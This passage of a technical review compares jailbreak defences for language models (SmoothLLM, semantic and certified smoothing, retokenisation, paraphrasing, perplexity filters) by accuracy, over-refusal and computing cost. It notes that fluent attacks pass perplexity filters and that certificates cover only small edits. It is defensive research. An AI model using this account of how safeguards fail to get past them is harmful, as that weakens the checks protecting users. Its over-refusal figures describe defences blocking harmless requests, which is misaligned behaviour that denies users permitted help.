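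Alternatively, Lin and colleagues may have scored answers to the reworded copies, as they do in an example in the paper. In that example, the model ignores a request for lower-case letters after the damage but obeys it after the repair. This reading implies worse answers rather than the over-refusal implied by the first.

### Does preserving meaning remove the trade-off?

Rewording does not have to lower accuracy. In *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (2026), models answered several rephrasings of each question, and combining the answers gave higher accuracy than a single answer on average over six benchmarks. This method was also more accurate than repeated answers to the original wording on five of the six. A program can compare and combine the answers to these benchmarks. SemanticSmooth instead returns one reply to one reworded prompt, so an error in that rewording directly affects the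 reply the user sees.

For example, one of the printed rewordings changes a request to write a film review into "Wrote a detailed review", which is no longer a request. The single-rewording results for SemanticSmooth show the same trade-off as SmoothLLM. Correcting the spelling preserved most of Vicuna's IFEval score but gave little protection against PAIR. Summarising protected better but lowered the score by 17.7 points.

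The learned choice improves on both mainly by editing apparently ordinary prompts lightly and apparent attacks heavily. This makes it partly a jailbreak detector, and it loses little accuracy only if it recognises harmless prompts correctly. Ji and colleagues trained it on other prompts from IFEval, though it also did well on AlpacaEval, which was not in its training data.

Harmless prompts that resemble attacks would be a harder test than IFEval and AlpacaEval, which contain mostly ordinary requests, so good scores on those benchmarks are weak evidence of how the method handles such prompts. For a novelist's request for a scene about fraud, the network might select a summary, which could remove details the novelist needs. For an attack that looks ordinary, it may select only a spelling correction.

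### What Certified Semantic Smoothing can guarantee

Certified Semantic Smoothing (February 2026) makes many copies of the user's text, hides random tokens in each, and takes a vote over them. It leaves the surrounding template intact and assumes that an attacker cannot change it. It also fine-tunes Llama 3 8B on harmful requests with missing tokens, so that the model can recognise the intent from what remains.

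The certificate covers an attacker who replaces up to r of the N tokens in the user's text. If every copy keeps k tokens, the probability that a copy contains none of the replaced ones is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

Those copies are the same as before the attack. In the worst case, every other copy switches from the most common verdict to the runner-up. If p_A and p_B are the two verdicts' shares before the attack, the result cannot change as long as

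p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ)

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each copy keeps 10, and the attacker replaces 5. Then ρ is 0.58, and the condition holds if more than about 92% of copies originally led to a refusal.

Because p_A − p_B cannot exceed 1, ρ must be more than one half, so no guarantee is possible when copies keep 50% or more of the tokens. If copies keep 70%, for example, a single replaced token appears in 70% of them and decides the vote if it changes the verdict in each one.

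The developers nevertheless recommend keeping 70% and report a median certified change of 8 tokens at that setting. Their proof gives the condition above, but their theorem has 1 − 2ρ on the right instead of 2 − 2ρ, which makes the condition too weak. The table compares the reported figures with the maximum the proof allows.

| Tokens kept | Reported median certified change | Most the proof allows | Accuracy on MMLU |
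|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 tokens | 6 tokens | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 tokens | 1 token | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 tokens | none | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 tokens | none | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 token | none | 68.3% |

By this calculation, the trade-off is much worse than the developers suggest. At the settings shown, guaranteeing the result against even one replaced token would lower MMLU accuracy by about 12 points compared with keeping 90% of the tokens. Guaranteeing it against six would lower accuracy to nearly the 25% expected from guessing.

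The MMLU figures compare only different shares of tokens kept, so they do not show how much accuracy the fine-tuning saved. The main results also list a "benign accuracy", supposedly measured on MMLU, of 96.5% without a defence and 94.1% with 70% of tokens kept. These figures cannot measure the same thing as the 67.9% in the table. The claim that the defence causes almost no loss of accuracy is therefore hard to check.

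Apart from the certificate, the developers report a measured ASR between 0.8% and 1.5% for three attacks, two of them fluent, with 70% of tokens kept. But they also report that a perplexity filter let through 45.3% of GCG attacks. Robey et al., Lin et al. and Hase et al. all found that such filters stopped nearly all of these attacks. Different models and thresholds may explain part of the gap, but the results need an independent test.

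SelfDenoise has a similar certificate for word replacements, and its settings better fit the mathematics behind it. Ji and colleagues had to hide 70% of the words in film reviews and 80% in news articles to certify classifications against changes to 5% of the words, but they hid only 5% of the words in the tests where clean accuracy barely changed.

### Why certification takes 100,000 samples

As with α in SmoothLLM, a few copies give only a rough estimate of p_A. If ten copies all lead to a refusal, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 0.50. If 100,000 copies all do, the lower limit rises above 0.9999. Certified Semantic Smoothing uses 100,000 copies and the same 99.9% confidence level.

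The developers report a response time of about two seconds with the defence on, which is almost certainly too short for 100,000 runs of the model. Certification would therefore have to be done in advance, on a set of test prompts. A live system that votes over fewer copies is somewhat more likely to return the wrong verdict, even on a prompt with a valid certificate.

*CluCERT* aims to strengthen certification by grouping noisy copies by meaning and filtering out unhelpful ones. It also uses quick synonym substitutions to reduce computation. Better estimates of this kind can enlarge the set of edits that a certificate covers, but the certificate still gives no guarantee for edits outside that set.

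### A bounded edit is not an arbitrary prompt

As *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* explains, a certified defence has a guarantee over an explicitly specified set of changes. For token replacements, the guarantee has this form:

for every x′ that differs from x in at most r tokens, the verdict on x′ equals the verdict on x

Safety against jailbreaks would require something else:

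for every harmful prompt x′, the system refuses

The first statement concerns the neighbourhood of one tested prompt x. If the model wrongly answers x, the certificate guarantees that it will also answer the nearby versions. The certificate does not protect against harmful prompts outside the neighbourhood. The GCG suffixes in the SemanticSmooth experiments were 20 tokens long, but the proof allows only six, even with 90% of the text hidden. PAIR rewrites the whole request, so its prompts may share few tokens with the original.

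Enlarging the neighbourhood runs into the limit that Chen and colleagues found, because a small edit can make a harmful request harmless. If a system were certified to refuse every one-word variant of "How do I kill a person?", it would have to refuse "How do I kill a process?", a routine computing question. Similarly, when a system classifies reviews, replacing "good" with "bad" should change the label.

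## What the defences cost in accuracy, refusals and computing

Researchers who propose a defence usually measure its drawbacks themselves, on models and settings they choose. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues instead ran eleven jailbreak defences on the same six small open models and measured accuracy, over-refusal and computing use for each. SmoothLLM, retokenisation and self-paraphrasing alter the prompt, while a perplexity filter only refuses prompts that look too unlikely.

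### Accuracy under one protocol

The accuracy tests were GSM8K, IFEval and three subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU in which most questions have ten options. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the models, with the MMLU-Pro subjects in the last three columns.

| Model and defence | GSM8K | IFEval | Health | Law | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 81 | 75 | 53 | 31 | 48 |
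| Llama 3.1 8B, SmoothLLM | 55 | 65 | 51 | 31 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retokenisation | 63 | 39 | 15 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, self-paraphrasing | 64 | 18 | 12 | 26 | 22 |
| Mistral 7B, no defence | 55 | 51 | 42 | 24 | 26 |
| Mistral 7B, SmoothLLM | 44 | 45 | 41 | 24 | 24 |
| Mistral 7B, retokenisation | 32 | 24 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B, self-paraphrasing | 32 | 19 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen2 7B, no defence | 80 | 54 | 49 | 31 | 56 |
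| Qwen2 7B, SmoothLLM | 72 | 50 | 48 | 31 | 56 |
| Qwen2 7B, retokenisation | 68 | 41 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| Qwen2 7B, self-paraphrasing | 65 | 19 | 29 | 22 | 27 |

Zhang and colleagues found that with SmoothLLM, Llama lost 26 points on GSM8K and 10 on IFEval, Mistral lost 11 and 6, and Qwen2 lost 8 and 4. Ji and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both found IFEval losses above 20 points with SmoothLLM. Zhang and colleagues may have found smaller losses because they used milder settings, but they do not state how many characters they changed.

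SmoothLLM was far from the worst of the eleven defences. One that first asks the model to analyse the user's intention cut Mistral's GSM8K score from 55% to 1%.

### Digits, format rules and prose

A likely reason for the large GSM8K losses is that a model can often infer a garbled word but not a garbled number. Zhang and colleagues did not sort errors by which part of the problem the typos changed, so this is an inference. If SmoothLLM changes 10% of the characters, a problem with six digits keeps all of them in only about 53% of copies (0.9⁶). Most replacements are letters or symbols, which remove the digit, and a few are other digits, which change the number without any sign of an error.

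Format requirements are probably fragile for a similar reason, since a model that misreads one fails IFEval's check even if its reply is otherwise good. Errors are easier to recover from on multiple-choice questions, because a model whose result isn't among the options can try again.

The MMLU-Pro results partly support this explanation. Llama lost 11 points in maths and 2 in health, while Mistral lost 2 in maths and 1 in health. Qwen2 lost nothing in maths and about 1 point in health.

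SmoothLLM changed the law scores by 0.000 in all three models. With about 1,300 law questions, one more or one fewer correct answer would change a score by 0.0008, so each model must have answered exactly as many correctly with the defence as without it. If typos had changed even 5% of the answers from right to wrong or back, an exact tie would happen about one time in twenty for each model. Three ties suggest that the scored answers came from unaltered questions, so the scores are not good evidence that long prose survives typos.

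### Retokenisation and self-paraphrasing

Retokenisation changes how text is split into tokens without changing any letters. A tokeniser normally builds long tokens by merging shorter pieces. Jain and colleagues skip a random share of these merges, so "studying" might become "study" and "ing". They reasoned that an optimised suffix depends on particular tokens, whereas a model has seen ordinary words broken up before.

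Skipping 40% of the tokeniser's merges cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, another early open chatbot. On AlpacaEval, Vicuna's score fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. The defence also made harmful requests without an adversarial suffix slightly more likely to succeed. Jain and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to refuse normally tokenised requests and carries over poorly to requests split into smaller tokens.

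Zhang and colleagues also found that four of the six models refused fewer plainly unsafe questions with retokenisation than with no defence. They measured much larger accuracy losses than those on AlpacaEval, especially on IFEval, where Llama fell from 75% to 39%. Since retokenisation removes no information from the text, these results fit the earlier finding that models answer worse when words are split into unfamiliar pieces.

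In self-paraphrasing, the model rewrites the prompt and then answers the paraphrase. All three models scored 18% or 19% on IFEval with this defence, whatever they scored without it. A paraphrase can keep the topic of a request but drop the requirement that IFEval's program checks. On MMLU-Pro, Mistral scored between 8% and 11%, about the same as random guessing. The paraphrases may have merged or relabelled the answer options, which would prevent a model from giving the right letter even if it had worked out the answer.

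A stronger paraphraser lowers performance less. When Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT reword the prompts, AlpacaEval performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Part of that loss occurred because ChatGPT sometimes answered the prompt instead of rewording it. AlpacaEval may fail to detect dropped requirements that IFEval detects, as seems to have happened with RESTA.

### Two other measurements of SmoothLLM

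Two earlier comparisons used MMLU questions and reached opposite conclusions about SmoothLLM. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (Mai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on U-Bench, a set of 570 MMLU questions reworded to resemble user prompts. SmoothLLM lowered accuracy by one point for Vicuna and Llama 3 and left it unchanged for the other five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo.

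Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, found a very large loss. Gradient Cuff is their own jailbreak detector, which measures how sharply a model's tendency to refuse changes when a program adds noise to the prompt's embeddings. They compared it with SmoothLLM and a perplexity filter:

| Defence | MMLU accuracy, Llama 2 7B | MMLU accuracy, Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 41.1% | 48.7% |
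| Gradient Cuff | 37.8% | 46.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 27.1% | 30.3% |

SmoothLLM left Llama 2 about 2 points above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 16 for the filter.

The settings explain most of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues replaced 20% of the characters in 110 copies of each prompt. Mai and colleagues replaced 10% in two copies, also ran the original prompt, and assessed the three answers together. One of the three answers therefore came from an unaltered prompt, which probably limited the drop in their score. Using 110 copies did not offset the heavier damage, because SmoothLLM returns the answer to just one damaged copy. At gentler settings, SmoothLLM's developers measured losses of 6 to 8 points for Llama 2.

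The scoring method also affects how much accuracy a defence appears to lose. Mai and colleagues counted any answer in the wrong format as incorrect, and an older Mistral model scored only 18% with no defence because it often ignored the format. A score that low leaves little room for a defence to reduce it further. The same model reached 50% after fine-tuning to remove harmful knowledge, which Mai and colleagues attribute to better formatting.

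SmoothLLM greatly reduced accuracy in Hu and colleagues' experiments but led models to reject only slightly more jailbreaks than the filter did. Across six attacks, Llama 2 rejected 76% of jailbreaks with SmoothLLM and 73% with the filter. For Vicuna, the figures were 41% and 40%. The difference was larger when GPT-4 judged whether the replies were harmful, with an attack success rate for Vicuna of 24% with SmoothLLM and 32% with the filter. Hu and colleagues explain that heavy typos had removed the harmful meaning from many requests, so the model answered something harmless. The same typos would also lower accuracy by changing the meaning of exam questions.

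### Perplexity filters

Unlike perplexity smoothing, a perplexity filter doesn't rewrite prompts, so it doesn't affect the answers to prompts below its threshold. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro scores for Llama, Mistral and Qwen2 were identical with and without the filter. IFEval scores fell by 1.1 to 1.3 points, probably because the filter refused a few oddly worded prompts.

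The threshold is hard to choose. Jain and colleagues set it at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter then caught essentially every GCG prompt, but it also flagged from 2.7% of harmless AlpacaEval prompts, when Falcon computed the perplexity, to 11.1%, when Vicuna did.

Jain and colleagues also tried a windowed filter, which scores the prompt in chunks of ten tokens and refuses it if any chunk's perplexity is too high. Ordinary text before an attack suffix can lower the average perplexity of the whole prompt, but a chunk of gibberish still scores high. When the attack program also searched for low perplexity, its prompts almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. The windowed filter flagged 8.9% of harmless prompts on average, compared with 6.3% for the plain filter. Jain and colleagues considered refusing one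 harmless request in ten "untenable".

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, looked for the best single threshold using GPT-2. They compared about 1,400 GCG prompts with about 175,000 ordinary ones, most of them from datasets for training or testing models. They judged each threshold by a score called F₂:

F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R)

In the F₂ score, R is the share of attacks the filter catches, and P is the share of its alarms that are real attacks. R has more weight than P, so false alarms lower the score less than missed attacks do. The best threshold was about 1,000, with an F₂ of 91.6% excluding jailbreaks written by people.

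The filter's F₂ score of 91.6% implies that it flagged at most 0.6% of ordinary prompts. The test set held 359 machine-made attacks and about 26,000 ordinary prompts. Even if the filter caught every attack, more than about 165 false alarms would have pushed the score below 91.6%. Alon and Kamfonas still call false alarms a significant challenge, because some ordinary prompts had ten times the perplexity of the attacks.

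### Why one filter can spare exam questions and refuse chat

Zhang and colleagues found that the filter raised the rate at which models fully refused harmless requests from 1.6%–2.8% to 43%–45%. The requests came from Open Assistant, a collection of real user queries. The same filter did not change scores on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro.

The refusals almost certainly come from the filter, not the models. Subtracting each model's own refusals leaves between 41.3 and 42.1 points for all six, as one would expect if one filter with one threshold rejected the same prompts every time.

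The style of the prompts could produce both results. Perplexity averages over tokens, so one unlikely token matters more in a short text. If a typo makes one token 10,000 times less likely, the perplexity of a prompt with n tokens rises by a factor of

10,000^(1/n)

The factor is 6.3 for five tokens and 1.1 for 100 tokens. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 assigns a perplexity of 137 to "This film is good" and 1,045 to "This film is goodd". The extra letter would take the sentence past a threshold of 1,000.

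Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity in single words and short phrases from conversations, especially when they contained misspellings, code, mathematical expressions, odd symbols or languages other than English. Perplexity is undefined for a one-token prompt such as "hi", because there is no earlier token to predict it from, so a program needs a separate rule for such prompts. GSM8K and MMLU-Pro questions are longer and have been edited.

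The computing figures of Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the filter tended to reject short prompts. With the filter on, the average prompt to Mistral grew from 41 to 53 tokens, although a filter adds no text. Average output length rose too, although a large share of short refusals should have lowered it. These averages most likely cover only the prompts that passed the filter. If so, the rejected prompts averaged about 25 tokens, half the length of the others.

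The results also depend on the threshold, which Zhang and colleagues do not state. A low threshold would reject more prompts of every kind, though theirs cannot have been low enough to reject ordinary exam questions. The next table compares their results with those of the other studies. Where a model refuses some prompts even without a defence, the last column gives the increase in refusals.

| Study | Threshold | Harmless prompts | Refusals due to the filter |
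|---|---|---|---|
| Alon and Kamfonas | 1,000, GPT-2 | Mostly dataset prompts | At most 0.6% |
| Mai and colleagues | 1,000, Llama 2 | Questions with alarming words | 0 points |
| Hu and colleagues | Set to refuse 5% | Chat instructions, very short ones removed | 5% to 6% |
| Jain and colleagues | Highest among harmful requests | AlpacaEval | 6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not stated | XSTest | 12 points |
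| Zhang and colleagues | Not stated | Open Assistant | 42 points |

The two rows from Zhang and colleagues share a filter, so the gap between 12 and 42 points must come from the prompts. XSTest usually produces more over-refusal than ordinary queries, but here it produces less. Its questions contain alarming words, but researchers wrote them as complete sentences. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which describes Google's work on attacks hidden in retrieved text such as emails, also warns that a single threshold may not suit all topics, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

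### Reading accuracy together with refusals

An accuracy test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, but only for the prompts in the test. If the filter rejects a share r of prompts regardless of difficulty, then

accuracy with the filter = (1 − r) × accuracy without it

The filter rejected no GSM8K problems, so Llama's accuracy stayed at 81%. If users typed similar problems in a style that made the filter reject 42% of them, accuracy would fall to 47%, below the 55% that Llama scored with SmoothLLM.

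Zhang and colleagues recommend rule-based filters as "often the safest default" for general-purpose assistants, because they preserve accuracy and need little computing. Their own Open Assistant results make this hard to accept, since people type short, informal requests to such assistants. The advice suits a service with long, uniform prompts much better, provided the operator first checks the threshold on real traffic.

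One way to keep a perplexity filter but refuse fewer harmless prompts is to consider prompt length as well. Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length, since GCG prompts are long while many harmless prompts with high perplexity are very short. This raised F₂ from 91.6% to 99.1% on machine-made attacks. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks but none of the 23 jailbreaks that people had written.

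Jain and colleagues suggest sending prompts that the filter flags to a second defence instead of refusing them. If that defence generates six answers per prompt and the filter flags 6% of requests, the average request needs 1.3 answers (0.94 + 0.06 × 6). If the filter flags 42%, the average is 3.1. Harmless prompts that the filter flags would then get less accurate answers instead of refusals. Fluent jailbreaks would still pass the filter and reach the model without the second defence. Mai and colleagues found that the filter did not reduce the success of any of their six attacks, which produce readable text.

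### Over-refusal from altered prompts

The table shows the rate of full refusals of harmless prompts, averaged over the six models in Zhang and colleagues' study. It leaves out partial refusals because the published figures for these appear to include full refusals for some models but not others. For Phi-3.5 with retokenisation, the full and partial refusal rates add up to 111%.

| Defence | Open Assistant | XSTest |
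|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 3.4% | 8.9% |
| Self-paraphrasing | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Retokenisation | 24.6% | 19.3% |
| Perplexity filter | 43.8% | 16.5% |

SmoothLLM adds little over-refusal on ordinary queries but roughly doubles it on XSTest, possibly because typos can damage the words that make a question harmless. If "mosquito" is garbled in "How do I kill a mosquito?", for example, "kill" becomes the clearest word. Mai and colleagues found a similar increase on 500 harmless or borderline questions of this kind, with average refusals rising from 15% to 24%. Both rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the study counted partial refusals and took half of its questions from a set labelled controversial.

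Hu and colleagues report almost no over-refusal for SmoothLLM, 0.4% on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna. They used ordinary instructions and searched the replies for phrases such as "I cannot", so a confused reply to a garbled question counted as an answer. SmoothLLM also had the lowest MMLU accuracy in the same experiments. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't guarantee high accuracy, or vice versa.

Retokenisation led to refusals of about a quarter of ordinary queries. Some of these may reflect confusion rather than caution. In an example from Jain and colleagues, Vicuna replied to a heavily retokenised prompt by asking for clarification, which a judge could count as a refusal.

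Self-paraphrasing produced few extra refusals, but it also made most models answer more of the plainly unsafe questions. The paraphrases seem to remove warning signs from both harmful and harmless prompts.

### Tokens, delay and energy

Zhang and colleagues also measured the average cost of answering an Open Assistant request. These are the figures for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Defence | Input tokens | Output tokens | Delay | Energy |
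|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 504 | 12.5 s | 3,005 J |
| Perplexity filter | 77 | 544 | 13.4 s | 3,265 J |
| Retokenisation | 120 | 459 | 11.4 s | 2,766 J |
| Self-paraphrasing | 183 | 568 | 14.1 s | 3,421 J |
| SmoothLLM | 404 | 3,016 | 75.2 s | 17,883 J |

The paper reports that SmoothLLM increases delay and energy use by more than 400%. The table shows an increase of about 500%, to six times the undefended level. Input and output tokens also rise about sixfold on all six models, so the program evidently generated six answers per request. It could have answered six altered copies of the prompt, or five altered copies and the original.

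The second possibility would help explain the ties on law questions. If the program returned the answer to the original prompt whenever the vote found no jailbreak, accuracy would not change. But then GSM8K accuracy should not have dropped either, unless the defence misclassified many arithmetic problems as jailbreaks.

Output tokens account for nearly all of the delay and energy. Llama Guard, a separate model that screens answers, raised the input from 67 to 789 tokens but left the measured delay at 12.4 seconds. Llama used about 6 joules per output token with or without SmoothLLM. A defence that adds a long safety prompt therefore takes little time and energy compared with one that generates extra answers, although a customer charged for every input token would still pay more for the longer prompt.

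The delay depends heavily on whether the copies run at the same time. Zhang and colleagues' sixfold delay suggests that they ran their copies one after another. Hu and colleagues ran 110 copies in batches on one large graphics processor. Their time per request rose about tenfold, from 0.41 to 4.24 seconds, and memory use rose from 26 to 43 gigabytes. Mai and colleagues report an average delay of 0.83 seconds for two copies but say they did not measure time precisely. Running copies in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the number of tokens the provider has to generate.

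Hu and colleagues measured the filter's added time at 0.03 seconds. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* points out that the filter may add no computation if the protected model does the scoring, because a model computes token probabilities anyway.

All the models in these three comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may handle damaged text better and so lose less accuracy with SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM would still generate the same number of answers, and each could take more computing if the model reasons at length before answering.

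### Costs per instruction and per request

Unlike repairs to a fixed instruction, jailbreak defences have to run on every request, because the attacker's text arrives with the request. If a defence makes A model calls for each instruction and b for each sample, then n samples under one instruction take

A + b·n calls

The table counts the calls.

| Defence | Threat | Once per instruction | On every request |
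|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity smoothing | Malformed instructions | Up to about 240 GPT-2 calculations | One answer |
| Self-denoising, one repair | Malformed instructions | One short repair | One answer |
| Instruction ensembling | Malformed instructions | Five short repairs | Five answers |
| Perplexity filter | Jailbreaks | – | One perplexity calculation, then one answer or a refusal |
| Retokenisation | Jailbreaks | – | One answer to a longer input |
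| Self-paraphrasing | Jailbreaks | – | One paraphrase and one answer |
| SmoothLLM, N copies | Jailbreaks | – | N answers and N checks |

Instruction ensembling barely reduces clean accuracy, but with five answers per sample it needs about as much computation as SmoothLLM with six copies. Self-denoising needs much less because it repairs the instruction only once, which adds almost no computation per sample when thousands of samples share that instruction.

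This advantage disappears when every user writes a new instruction. With one sample per instruction, self-denoising takes two calls and ensembling takes ten. One of the two self-denoising calls only repairs the instruction, and the repair is short, so it adds less delay than a full answer would. Self-paraphrasing also writes one short text before answering, so it is a reasonable guide to the added delay. It increased the delay by 13% for Llama and 47% for Mistral.
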